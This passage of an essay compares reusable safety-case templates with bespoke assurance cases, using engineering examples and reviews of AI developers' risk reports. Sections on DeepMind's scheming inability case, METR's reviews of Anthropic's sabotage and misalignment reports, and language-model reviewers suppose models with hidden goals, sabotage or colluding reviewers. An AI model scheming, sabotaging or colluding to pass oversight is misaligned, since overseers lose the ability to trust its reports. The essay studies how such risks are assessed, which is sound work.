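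However, moving the doubt is useful, because a reviewer can challenge a claim such as "all hazards have been identified" but not a vague feeling that the step isn't quite strong enough. Bloomfield and Rushby also let developers stop when no credible doubt remains that would change the decision, though developers should record the doubts they accept. In practice, this is fairly close to the standard's advice to use judgement. Insisting on deduction is most valuable for steps like the operating-modes example, where engineers can list the possibilities and check them. It is less valuable for an open-ended side condition such as "there are no other hazards", where the deductive form adds little to the evidence.

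### Two libraries for machine learning

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) puts many of these ideas into practice. The firm Adelard produced the templates for Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory. They cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, a safety monitor, a sensor that uses machine learning, and changes to the system over time. The team had two unarmed systems in mind, an autonomous vehicle carrying equipment over fairly easy terrain and a surveillance drone.

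Bloomfield and colleagues offer what they call "templates", though these are closer to a kit of parts. They contrast two extremes: a template for a will, which needs only names and details because somebody has already done all the thinking, and a word-processor template, which handles the routine parts and leaves the thinking to the user. Because they wanted to help users develop their own understanding, they accompany each argument with a long discussion of the issues. They also warn that, for brevity, their diagrams often omit side conditions that a real case would need to include and justify.

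The templates have a generic structure for defeaters. The developer starts with a claim and their confidence in it, then lists specific reasons for doubt. A doubt might lead to new claims or new evidence, or turn out not to apply. The developer then reassesses their confidence, with a side condition that the reassessment method is valid. Bloomfield and colleagues say that this method is still a research topic, and that in many situations it will just be a judgement that the remaining doubts are no longer significant.

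To find defeaters, Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops in 2020 with people from the defence ministry and Dstl, and outside experts from the United States and Germany. The resulting tables pair each defeater with possible responses. For example, engineers may be unable to trace a requirement to any particular part of a neural network, and the suggested response is to compensate with more testing. Another defeater is that it may be impossible to identify all hazardous events, and the suggested response is to use simulations to look for more. Simulations don't remove that doubt, and the researchers acknowledge that responses may only reduce a defeater's impact, or may require the developer to claim less.

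In the monitor template, a machine-learning sensor works alongside simpler "guards", which trigger a recovery action, such as slowing down, if something looks wrong. An environmental guard checks for unfamiliar conditions, a health guard checks whether the sensor's model is performing poorly, and a behaviour guard checks for abnormal inputs or outputs. One possible health guard makes small random changes to an image and counts how often the model gives the same answer. If it gives the same answer for 95 out of 100 altered images, the confidence is 0.95. But a model can be consistently wrong about a scene unlike anything in its training data, so this check can't replace the environmental guard. A side condition therefore has to justify the combination of guards, and the template expands it into further defeaters and evidence from modelling.

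These templates have had more outside scrutiny than a company's private ones. The team published an interim version for comment and then revised it. They reported that the templates were well received, but the templates had not yet been filled in for a particular vehicle, so reviewers had assessed the arguments only on paper. The templates also omit some important topics, including the role of human operators and the assurance of the platforms that run the machine-learning software.

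AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York, divides the process of building a machine-learning component into six stages: defining the scope of the assurance, setting the component's safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it, and deploying it in the larger system. For each stage, AMLAS lists activities and the documents they should produce, and provides a GSN pattern that the developer fills in using those documents. The six completed patterns together form a safety case for the component.

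For a component that detects pedestrians at crossings, the development team would use the requirements stage to turn "the car must not hit people on the crossing" into measurable targets for detecting and locating people in images. At the data stage, the team would check whether the images cover different weather, lighting and types of pedestrian. AMLAS calls for verification data that the team has not seen, so that the developers cannot tune the model to pass, deliberately or not. This helps protect against confirmation bias even if nobody outside the company reads the case.

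AMLAS gives developers more direction than the Adelard templates, which are more useful to someone trying to find fault with the argument. But AMLAS relies on the engineers responsible for the whole system to supply the component's safety requirements. If they assume that the car will brake within half a second of a detection, and it takes two seconds, the car can still hit someone even if the developer completes all six stages correctly.

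### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

The main objection to building a case from reviewed parts is that safe parts don't necessarily make a safe whole. The York researchers Conmy and Bate note that engineers in other fields save money by reusing components, but that reuse is not yet well supported in safety-critical work because safety is an emergent property. It depends on how the parts behave together, as it did with Nimrod's fuel valve and hot-air duct.

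Arguments have the same problem. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's standard gives an example in which one part of a case needs some property to hold seven days a week, and another part shows that it holds from Monday to Friday. Both arguments may be flawless, but the second doesn't fully support the first. The standard recommends a "contract" between parts, in which the developer matches the claims, checks that their contexts are consistent, and confirms that the support is sufficient. This works well for differences that somebody has written down, but others are more subtle, such as a difference in processor speed between the test computer and the product. The standard says it is "extremely difficult" to know what context to record for a complex system.

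One defeater of this type in the Adelard templates is that an overzealous guard can make the wider system unsafe. If a guard stops a vehicle whenever the sensor's output is uncertain, the guard and the sensor may both meet their requirements, but the vehicle could still stop in front of a lorry.

The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of parts. With n parts there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 parts have 45 pairs and 20 have 190, not counting interactions among three or more. Most pairs won't matter, but somebody has to work out which ones do. The community cannot do this in advance if each developer combines the parts differently.

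Conmy and Bate argue that appropriate patterns can help here. For example, Kelly and McDermid's pattern for dividing a system into functions requires a claim that the functions don't interact or interact only harmlessly. The developer then has to address the problem, but the evidence must still come from the specific system. When parts are reviewed in advance, much of the doubt is therefore about how well each part fits the system and the other parts, rather than about the part itself.

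Reviewers of a full template, unlike reviewers of separate parts, can also examine how the parts fit together, at least for a typical product. A developer who assembles a case from a library gives up that review but gets an argument that suits the system better. The glue logic then has the fewest reviewers, even though it covers the interactions that nobody could check beforehand. If reviewers have limited time, it makes sense to spend most of it on the glue logic.

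## Which choice gets a case better reviewed

Reviewers rarely have time to check everything, so it matters how much of the checking they have to repeat for each system. Reviewing an assurance case involves three jobs:

- Soundness: if the lowest claims and the side conditions were all true, would they support the top claim?
- Fit: are the side conditions true of this system, and does it have hazards that the argument leaves out?
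- Evidence: are the tests, analyses and records genuine, relevant and strong enough?

If the maker of an infusion pump claims that the pump's software is free of common run-time errors, a reviewer checks soundness by asking whether a clean report from a reliable analyser would justify the claim. Checking fit means finding out whether the analyser can handle this pump's code. Checking the evidence means reading the record of anomalies to see whether the engineers had good reasons for closing them.

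A template lets a community check soundness once for each version of the template, but reviewers must still check fit and evidence for every system. Suppose that a thorough check of soundness takes ten weeks, and fit and evidence take five weeks each. Forty pumps with bespoke cases would need 800 weeks of review, while forty with cases built on one template would need 410. Even if the community spent 100 weeks on soundness, the total would be only 500. These figures are invented, and the saving would be smaller if soundness took up less of the work.

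Checking a template's soundness also requires the least access. A template contains no trade secrets, so anybody can read it and object. Checking fit and evidence requires design documents, test logs and staff who will answer questions, all of which the developer controls. The community's approval of a template may also lead an examiner to check its fit less carefully.

### Twenty reviewers and a shared blind spot

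If n reviewers each have a probability p of finding a particular flaw, and they search independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose p is 0.2. Three reviewers, which may be more than a bespoke case gets, find the flaw 49% of the time, while twenty reviewers of a template find it 99% of the time.

Reviewers in the same field are not fully independent, though. Suppose there is a 10% chance that nobody in the field can see the flaw, perhaps because everybody learned the same mistake from a textbook. Twenty reviewers then miss it with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8^20, or about 11%. Another thousand reviewers would only bring that down to 10%. Three reviewers miss it about 56% of the time, so the template still does much better for any one system.

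But every case built on the template shares the flaw. If forty manufacturers use the template, there is an 11% chance that all forty arguments are flawed; otherwise none is. If the manufacturers instead write forty separate arguments, each with one flaw and three reviewers, the reviewers will miss about 22 of the flaws. On average the template is far better, with about four flawed arguments instead of 22. A regulator might still worry more about the template, because a hospital that discovers the flaw may have no other pump to switch to.

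Bespoke cases protect against shared mistakes only if their authors think differently from each other. Forty engineers with the same training could easily overlook the same problem in most of their arguments.

The number of reviewers also matters little if p is close to zero, as it was for the Nimrod adviser, whose representatives signed off reports they had not read.

### An outside review with little access

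The April 2026 review of Google DeepMind's scheming inability safety case for the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how much work the three jobs involve when reviewers start from scratch. Six people, some of whom had never worked on a safety case, each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified the intended meaning of the top claim before the review started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the reviewers had to rely on published documents.

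*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how a team reviewed the safety case. After some background reading, each reviewer read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that the group would not settle too early on one view. Two of them later examined every step of the argument, taking one branch each and then criticising each other's work. The team also sketched ways a model inside the company could cause harm, weighed the evidence, and wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that parts of the safety case fail. To offset the developer's confirmation bias, they set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

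The team's pooled notes from the first reading already contained many of the concerns they eventually raised. Members with more experience of AI and safety assurance noticed more. In terms of the calculation above, p varied a lot between reviewers, so a few well-chosen reviewers may be more useful than a large group.

Some of the most basic gaps concerned scope and definitions. The top claim is about "AI model X in deployment Y", and nobody had replaced these placeholders with a particular model and setting. The case covers internal deployment, but the reviewers couldn't tell whether this meant DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They also didn't know whether the "model" included its tools, memory and guardrails. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers adopted their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths, or thousands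 of casualties from one incident. The case was supposed to hold for immediate successors of the model within four months, but it gave no measurable way to determine whether it had expired.

The reviewers also found problems with the reasoning. One premise is that humans under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, from which DeepMind infers that an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional abilities to do so. The diagram lists threat modelling and examples as support for this premise, but the reviewers found only a short analogy with human employees. They then looked for counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes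 and lost more than $460 million. In both incidents, one bad change got past ordinary controls without anyone needing to be especially skilled or secretive. CrowdStrike is a good counterexample, but Knight Capital is a weaker one because its loss was less than half of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm.

They judged that DeepMind's tests moderately supported narrow claims about the tested tasks, but only weakly supported the broader claims about deployment. Weighing the evidence much as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend made them think harder about it, but they did not find the outputs directly useful.

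The reviewers skipped one step that Assurance 2.0 calls for, checking that any established theory the case cites suits the system, because DeepMind's case cited no external theory. They instead had to work out which theory the argument implicitly relied on, search for counterexamples, and read the literature cited in its support. This is fairly good evidence in favor of using templates and other reviewed parts, because checking soundness took time that the team could have spent on fit and evidence.

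But a template would not have supplied most of the missing facts. The case already had blanks for details of the model and the deployment, which nobody had filled in. Better contact with DeepMind would have helped more. The review team spent time writing its own risk analysis and system description, and says it might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material if the company had answered quickly.

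There are two reasons not to judge DeepMind too harshly on this review. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the case in a deployment decision or had published it as research, but they applied the standard for a deployment decision. They also judged the case partly against Assurance 2.0, and Robin Bloomfield, who co-created that framework, helped devise the review's method. The missing definitions would still be a problem under any framework.

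### Reviews with more access

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has had much better access to Anthropic. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted versions of its draft.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a later report, which argues that Claude Opus 4.6 poses a very low risk of contributing to a catastrophe through its own harmful actions. Anthropic gave METR a draft of an internal review and five passages that it withheld from the public. It also answered more than two dozen questions, partly in a shared chat channel. METR started on February 11 and sent a draft two weeks later. Anthropic then revised its report, and METR withdrew two significant criticisms and six minor ones. METR published its reviews of both versions and recommended that people read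 the earlier review, which covers the report as originally received. That is sensible, because people who read only the later review would not see how much had needed fixing.

Anthropic's private answers settled some of METR's doubts and raised others. METR had a significant concern that it lacked information about whether Anthropic's training tasks encouraged power-seeking. Anthropic shared more results from an automated scan of those tasks and explained that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them, but that staff had done a basic check of those. METR downgraded the concern to a minor one. Anthropic also told METR that one set of experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's abilities. This reassured METR about those experiments but made it slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the others.

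METR rated 15 claims in the revised report. It considered the information adequate for all 14 claims where that question applied, but had significant issues with the rigour of the analysis for seven claims, so access to adequate information did not ensure a good argument. The ratings don't measure soundness alone, because METR's idea of rigour includes how strongly the evidence supports a claim. Three of the seven claims concerned routes to catastrophe and relied on the same assessment of the model's alignment, so one weakness affected all three, much as a flaw in a template would affect cases across an industry.

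A survey of 16 Anthropic employees shows why somebody has to look at the original evidence. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6 could, with modest improvements to its tools, replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five initially said this was likely or already possible, and Anthropic followed up with them. In March, METR wrote that all five had changed their answers. Anthropic then provided the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up for METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which METR finished in April. One of the five turned out never to have directly answered the question. The lowest option on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have given the same answer. A template could include a rule against such coarse surveys, but somebody would still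 need the questionnaire to apply it.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report "inadequate to establish this". It relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field. A reviewer can therefore approve of a system while rejecting the case made for it. If the reviewer published only the verdict, other developers might mistake it for an endorsement of the argument.

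### Access, independence and public checking

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of both these METR reviews, although its control changed only the wording of one minor point in the review of the sabotage report. DeepMind's reviewers had far less information but did not describe such a veto. Reviewers with more information can therefore have less freedom to publish, and "independent" could mean either that reviewers have no stake in the result or that nobody can stop them publishing it.

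The arrangements between Anthropic and METR have since changed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". It said that evaluators need expertise, including in how evaluations go wrong, and independence, which rules out holding equity in the company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did not have this access for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published five days after the announcement. They worked only from the company's internal report, under older terms that included a veto.

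The November reviews used much more internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could disclose the redactions, and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to take much of METR's judgement on trust.

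Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because the companies do not make structured, standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute. A template would help. If the outline argument were public and people had already challenged it, a reviewer with private access could report whether each side condition held, even if the supporting data had to stay secret. Readers would still have to trust the reviewer about the facts, but they could check the reasoning.

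A bespoke argument can also be public. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its argument about misalignment under eight numbered claims, some with several subclaims. The report on Opus 4.6 had used four general claims and eight risk pathways. Every redesign gives reviewers a new outline to check, though Anthropic may have had good reasons to redesign an argument that METR had criticised.

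Both of these companies found skilled reviewers, so Rushby's concern that bespoke cases get few outside readers doesn't fit them very well. But they are among the most closely watched AI developers. His concern still seems right for companies like a small manufacturer of infusion pumps, which would struggle to find six outsiders willing to spend three months on its case.

### How reviewers decide that a case is good enough

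For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on assurance cases for real systems. The interviewees most often assessed confidence by having other people review the case, raising defeaters, and comparing the case with checklists. They preferred qualitative methods to numerical ones. They described obstacles including extra work, inadequate guidance, results that were subjective or hard to interpret, and doubts about whether the methods could be trusted. The researchers recruited through their professional networks, so the sample may not be representative, though they tried to cover a range of industries.

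The distrust of numbers has some basis. Diemert and colleagues recount that Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce the published examples of several confidence methods, mostly failed, and found some of the results implausible. Baconian probability, a simpler approach, counts how many identified defeaters the developer has resolved. One case might score 3 out of 3 and another 38 out of 40. The second may have been reviewed much more thoroughly, but a manager who wants a document that looks finished will prefer the first.

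If confidence in a case comes mostly from competent people reading it and raising objections, the shortage of such people is a serious constraint, and being able to check a template's soundness once is very useful. A template could also include guidance on how to challenge each step, which would address one of the obstacles practitioners mentioned.

Several researchers have published criteria for reviews. *LLMs as Judges* describes a method that Kelly proposed in 2007 and that the GSN standard now uses. The reviewer works out what the argument is, checks that the notation is correct, checks that the case expresses enough to be assessed, and then tries to criticise and defeat it. Chowdhury and colleagues proposed one criterion for the structure of a case and another for its content. In Holloway and Wasson's iTest method, the reviewer takes one argument step at a time and asks whether the syntax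 is proper, whether the premises are acceptable, whether the reasoning is acceptable, and whether accepting the conclusion is justified.

These methods are useful only if reviewers get as far as criticising the argument. The safety case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Kelly warned that reviewers may have to do "industrial archaeology" to find the argument, and may end up commenting on presentation instead of substance. Authors make this worse when they assume that reviewers know the system as well as they do.

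A familiar template would considerably shorten the early stages of review. It would shorten the final stage less, because many defeaters are specific to the system, and a community can address only the more general ones in advance.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read 500 pages in minutes, which makes it attractive for this work. *LLMs as Judges* converted published review criteria into formal rules, used the rules to write prompts, and had four models review assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 performed best, followed by GPT-4.1, with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash behind them. The models found some real weaknesses, but they sometimes made things up or gave comments too generic to be useful. *LLMs as Judges* concluded that people still had to refine the reviews.

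AI models have improved a great deal since that experiment, so its results are a poor guide to what current models can do. The experiment scored each review for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. Repeating it with newer models would still not measure the proportion of a case's flaws that they find, which is the p in the reviewer calculation. A better test would plant known flaws in real cases, including some with tidy-looking diagrams, and count how many the models and human experts each detect.

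Developers already use AI in this role. Anthropic's August report includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the misalignment assessment. Such a review may catch errors with little effort, but it isn't independent, because Anthropic built both the case and the reviewer. Using a reviewer from the same family as the models in the case is also a problem, because if Claude had hidden goals that the assessment missed, its approval would be very weak evidence that the assessment was sound.

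Running one model twenty times would not give the same protection as twenty independent reviewers, because the copies mostly share the same blind spots. When Anthropic used a model to scan its training tasks, METR recommended using several different language models for such reviews when they are important, ideally with people checking the results. This would make it less likely that models collude or that a single model misses something important.

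### Reusable records of defeaters

Reviewers of bespoke cases could also benefit from each other's work without sharing a template. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form for recording a defeater, so that the objection and the response to it are available for later versions of a system or other systems. They reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for good records. A card records what the defeater challenges, why it matters, who raised it and with what expertise, when and where it applies, how the developer has responded, and any risk that remains.

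One of their examples is a small drone that flies beyond its operator's sight. Its assurance case claims that the drone reliably detects nearby aircraft, partly because it combines several sensors, including radar and a camera. According to the card, combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify shared errors instead of cancelling them out. The card also lists the hidden assumption that sensor noise is the same in every environment. The response it lists is to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun, though this is not available on every airframe.

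A reviewer can learn a lot from this even if the next drone's argument is completely different. The card also makes the response easier to criticise, because it lists radar clutter as one possible cause of the problem, which keeping the camera away from the sun does not address. A record containing only "sensor disagreement: mitigated" would have hidden this mismatch.

Gohar and colleagues tried the cards in detail on only two systems, the drone and a molecular program that could be used to deliver drugs, and have released twelve more cards from seven systems. They have not yet studied whether practitioners find the cards useful or review cases better with them. They also warn about "defeater hacking", in which a developer records many minor objections, or leaves out the serious ones, to make the case look robust. Counting resolved defeaters would reward this behaviour. A shared library offers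 some protection, because a reviewer can ask why a well-known objection is missing, but only if the library contains that objection.

Like Yuan and Kelly's critical questions, the cards preserve the objections without prescribing the argument. Someone writing a bespoke case can therefore learn about dangers that other people discovered, which is part of what a template offers. But somebody still has to work out whether an objection to one argument applies to another, which would be easier if both cases had a common structure.

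### If review becomes cheap

Suppose AI gave every case the equivalent of ten more independent reviewers, each with the same 20% chance of finding a flaw. A bespoke case would go from three reviewers to 13, and the chance of missing the flaw would fall from 56% to about 15%. A template would go from 20 reviewers to 30, but the chance of missing the flaw would fall only from 11% to 10%, since nearly all the remaining risk comes from flaws that nobody in the field can see. The template's advantage would shrink from 45 percentage points to about five.

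This substantially weakens the argument that bespoke cases are untrustworthy because few people read them, but only if the AI reviewers are about as independent as separate people. If every developer used the same two or three models, those models' blind spots would affect all the bespoke cases, which would lose some of the variety that protects them from shared mistakes. A template would at least have had a range of human reviewers too.

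AI reviewers also do little to improve the review of fit and evidence unless they have access to more than the written case. An AI reviewer that saw only DeepMind's published case would have been no better able than the human team to work out what "deployment Y" meant. AI reviewers could help much more if developers let them inspect code, test logs and service records. With that access, one might have compared the Nimrod case's estimate of fuel leaks with the maintenance records in a few minutes. But if the developer chooses the model, writes its instructions and decides which records to provide, the result is still a form of self-review.

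Even if checking soundness took almost no effort, templates would still fix acceptance criteria in advance and make it easy to compare one product's evidence with another's. These are good reasons to use a template, but they differ from Rushby's original reason and apply mainly where the products are similar enough for one argument to suit them all.

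## What happens when an argument is reused

Even if AI made checking an argument's soundness almost effortless, someone would still have to find out whether the argument holds for the next system. Developers face this problem with or without templates, because engineers copy arguments from old cases, as Kelly and McDermid found. So the alternative to a reviewed template is often a copy of the last project's case rather than a new argument.

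### Structure, reasoning and evidence

Developers can reuse three parts of a case, and each part needs a different check.

- **Structure** is the arrangement of claims and subclaims. Somebody has to check whether the new system needs a claim that the old one didn't. If a new infusion pump has a wireless connection, a structure from an older pump may have no claim that outsiders cannot change the dose.
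- **Reasoning** is what makes subclaims or evidence support a higher claim. The side conditions have to hold for the new system. For example, "the pump stops when it detects a fault, so a fault cannot harm the patient" may be acceptable for a painkiller. It is false for a drug that is keeping up the patient's blood pressure, because stopping that drug can kill.
- **Evidence** consists of test results, analyses and service records. Somebody has to check that it concerns the version, settings and conditions of the new system. A test of the old battery says little about a pump with a new one.

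A study showing that an analyser reliably detects division by zero is evidence about a method, so it can support many cases, as long as the developers use the analyser as it was used in the study. The analyser's report on one pump's code is evidence about a product and supports a claim about that code only.

### The run-time-error argument on a second pump

Suppose the manufacturer in the made-up example builds a second pump. Its engineers write new software and choose a cheaper processor, which needs a different compiler (the program that turns source code into instructions for the processor). They also change the static analyser's settings so it finishes overnight. The manufacturer wants to reuse its argument from the first pump: static analysis left no unresolved anomalies, so the software is free of common run-time errors.

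The new compiler could make this claim false even where the engineers copied the old code exactly, because the size of an ordinary integer in the programming language C can vary, within limits, between compilers. Suppose the software stores drug volume in microlitres, so a full 50-millilitre syringe is 50,000. An integer on the first pump has 32 bits and can hold values up to about two billion, but on the second it has 16 bits and can't exceed 32,767. The software on the second pump might then read a full syringe as −15,536 microlitres.

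If nobody configures the analyser for the smaller integers, it will still assume 32 bits and report no overflow. A clean report is then equally likely with or without this error, so it scores 0 on the Kemeny and Oppenheim measure as evidence about the error. The three lines of the argument would still read the same, apart from the name of the pump.

| Part of the argument | Does it survive? | Work for the second pump |
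|---|---|---|
| Claim that the software has no common run-time errors | Yes, as something to show | Check that the list of errors suits the new software |
| Step from a clean report to the claim | Yes, if the side conditions hold | Establish both side conditions again |
| Side condition that the analyser catches every listed error in this kind of code | Not automatically | Compare the code, compiler and settings with those in the analyser's validation |
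| Side condition that the analysed code is the installed code | No | Record how engineers built and installed the new software |
| Studies of the analyser's accuracy | In part | Check that they cover the same version and settings |
| Analysis report | No | Run the analysis again |
| Explanations for closed anomalies | No | Use them only as hints |

Engineers may be tempted to copy the old explanations because the warnings can look identical. For example, they may have closed a division-by-zero warning on the first pump because its flow rate could never be zero. If the second pump has a pause button that sets the rate to zero, that explanation is wrong for it.

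The manufacturer therefore keeps the wording of the argument but has to redo most of the technical work. Keeping the wording still saves some effort, because the engineers know which facts to establish. But a manager who sees that the argument is "90% complete" on the first day could badly underestimate what remains.

### How reuse goes wrong

Kelly and McDermid found problems with haphazard copying, and Wassyng and colleagues add that engineers may not understand the underlying argument well enough. They can then easily put it in the wrong context, as with the second pump. Engineers can misapply reviewed patterns too. Ayukawa, Gutsche and colleagues say this sometimes happens with patterns for machine-learning systems, because people make mistakes with complex patterns and because the engineers are not always experts in machine learning. Better wording would help with the complexity, but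 an engineer who doesn't know how a model can fail will struggle to judge whether a side condition about it is true.

Copied text causes more ordinary mistakes. If the old pump's name is still in the new case, a reviewer will probably notice and become suspicious of the rest. A copied number is much harder to notice. "The alarm sounds 30 minutes before the battery runs out" looks fine in any pump's safety case, even if the new pump has a smaller battery.

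Teams can also forget why a step was included. Suppose the analyser could not analyse the code that responds to key presses, so the first team inspected that code by hand. The case records the inspection but not the reason for it. The next team sees that the analyser has already checked the software, decides the inspection is redundant, and drops it. A template can preserve the reason if its committee wrote it down, but it also lets people complete a case without knowing the reason. Templates could therefore make teams more or less likely to lose track of why a step is needed.

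Finally, people can fill in a template's gaps without thinking. Wassyng and colleagues concede that templates invite this "mindless compliance", but expect acceptance criteria to limit it. In the pump example, the criteria help only if the committee chose the right ones. The second pump meets the criterion "no unresolved anomalies" with an analysis that could not have found the overflow. A criterion requiring the analyser's integer size to match the compiler's would have caught the problem. Acceptance criteria therefore protect mainly against mistakes that the committee foresaw.

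Following a template without thinking can still do some good. A manufacturer that runs a static analyser only because the template requires it may still find a buffer overflow. The harm comes when the manufacturer or the examiner takes the completed template as evidence that somebody has thought about the pump.

### Two case studies from York

The best-described trials of argument patterns are the two by Hawkins and colleagues. Their patterns treat software design as a series of levels, from the overall architecture down to the source code. At every level, the developer has to show four things:

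- The software meets its safety requirements.
- Those requirements suit this level of the design and trace back to the level above.
- The design at this level has not introduced hazardous errors.
- Somebody has worked out what could go wrong at this level and how to mitigate it.

One trial used the Wildcat, a prototype driverless all-terrain vehicle from BAE Systems that follows a GPS route. If it loses the GPS signal, it estimates its position from its own motion and other sensors, and the error in that estimate can grow without limit. The researchers who applied the patterns had never used them before and had little experience of safety cases. They built only part of a case, covering the danger of hitting a stationary object after losing the signal.

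Using the patterns exposed a gap almost immediately. The researchers had specified what the vehicle should do, which was to keep to its last good path until the signal returned, but the patterns start with what the software could do wrong. The researchers therefore had to write down how the software could contribute to the hazard, which was by failing to plan a safe path when the signal is lost or blocked. They then broke this down into software requirements, such as stopping the vehicle if the signal is missing for more than 30 seconds.

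The other trial concerned a safety-critical avionics system early in development. A Controller program did the system's normal work, and a separate Safety Monitor blocked any output that would violate a defined safety property. Engineers had written these properties in a formal mathematical language. The patterns required direct evidence at each level of the design that the software satisfied the properties.

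System tests did provide that evidence, but the tests of smaller units only showed that each unit matched its own design. If a designer had misunderstood a safety property, a unit could match its design, pass every test, and still allow a dangerous output. The patterns highlighted this gap and the lack of any analysis of hazardous failures below the architecture level. The development team also said that much of its usual work was general assurance that did not address specific ways the software could contribute to a hazard.

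These results are encouraging because in both trials people used the patterns to find missing work rather than to cover it up. But the studies had no comparison group, and a good checklist or an experienced engineer working without a pattern might have found the same gaps. The evidence that the patterns are easy to use is mostly that newcomers applied them with "relative ease". Researchers trying out a method also have less reason to take shortcuts than engineers facing a submission deadline. The team concluded that users need clearer instructions, particularly for large and complex cases.

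### Experiments in Japan

Shuichiro Yamamoto of Nagoya University began with problems he had seen while teaching people to write assurance cases. *An evaluation of argument patterns to reduce pitfalls of applying assurance case* (Yamamoto and Matsuno, 2013) describes mistakes that Japanese software engineers are prone to make and proposes patterns to prevent them. Yamamoto and Matsuno evaluated the patterns by developing a case for a system that manages devices on a local computer network. Because it was not yet clear how effective such patterns were, Yamamoto ran a related experiment the same year, reported in *An Experiment on Dependability Case Development based on Argumentation Patterns* (2013). *An Evaluation of Argument Patterns Based on Data Flow* (Yamamoto, 2014) reports a trial on a smart card application of patterns based on diagrams of how data moves through a system. Network devices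 and smart cards are fairly different, so these studies are some evidence that patterns are widely usable, but usability on one system at a time doesn't show that the resulting arguments are sounder.

Yamamoto, Morisaki and Atsumi (2017) explain in *A Practical Approach to develop assurance case* that earlier work had produced more than 50 patterns for different kinds of engineering document, and that each new kind of model needed another one. They replaced these patterns with a general procedure. Because any model consists of elements and relationships, the procedure divides a claim about the model into claims about each element and relationship, and then into claims that the developers have dealt with the risks to each.

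They built a tool to do this and tested it on a diagram of the tool's own architecture. The resulting case had 218 claims and 165 items of evidence. Building it took 275 minutes by hand and 47 minutes with the tool, including 28 spent describing the diagram in a form the tool could read.

This saves a lot of time, but only in drafting. Forty-seven minutes for 165 items of evidence is about 17 seconds each, which isn't long enough to find a test report, let alone judge it. The manual version allowed only 100 seconds each. The study covered one system and did not measure whether either case was sound. The procedure also depends on the diagram. If engineers had drawn the Nimrod's fuel and hot-air systems without a line connecting them, the tool would not have produced a claim about fuel reaching the hot duct.

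The same paper describes a small experiment in which a gap in the argument was useful. A final-year undergraduate worked from a 3,584-line specification for secure internet connections and identified 11 places where the argument needed a piece of code as evidence. The student then searched a 3,469-line file from OpenSSL, a widely used program for such connections, and found code for ten of them. The missing piece corresponded to a real vulnerability in OpenSSL. The experiment involved only one student and one file, and the vulnerability was apparently already known, but it shows a good way to use an outline argument. The student checked whether the evidence existed in the software and left the gap open when it didn't. Somebody trying to finish the document might have filled the gap with a general reference to the source code.

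In another experiment, 14 graduate students wrote cases arguing that an electric kettle heats water safely, and two others reviewed them. The reviewers first read the cases directly and raised an average of about three problems per case. They then redrew each case as a diagram linking the kettle's parts, risks and safety measures, and raised nearly ten. Some of the increase may have come from seeing each case twice, since the diagrams always came second. Many cases listed plenty of risks and included evidence but gave no measures against any of the risks, which shows that a case can easily have all the usual components without containing much of an argument.

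### Do safety cases work at all?

None of these studies had comparable teams write cases for the same system, some from a template and some bespoke, and then had outsiders count the flaws. No later study seems to have done so either. *Assurance of System Safety* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2019) surveyed two decades of work on patterns for designing safe systems and arguing that they are safe, and found a lack of research on how patterns improve safety claims.

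The lack of evidence extends to safety cases in general. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins describe the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases as weak. Most of it comes from interviews, literature reviews, and accounts of big projects that amount to "little more than detailed anecdotes". All three work at York, and Hawkins and Alexander worked on the two pattern trials, so they have no obvious reason to understate the evidence. They also write that there are very few reports of pattern reuse, particularly between organisations, mainly because so few people publish their experiences. Actual reuse could therefore be much higher than the literature suggests.

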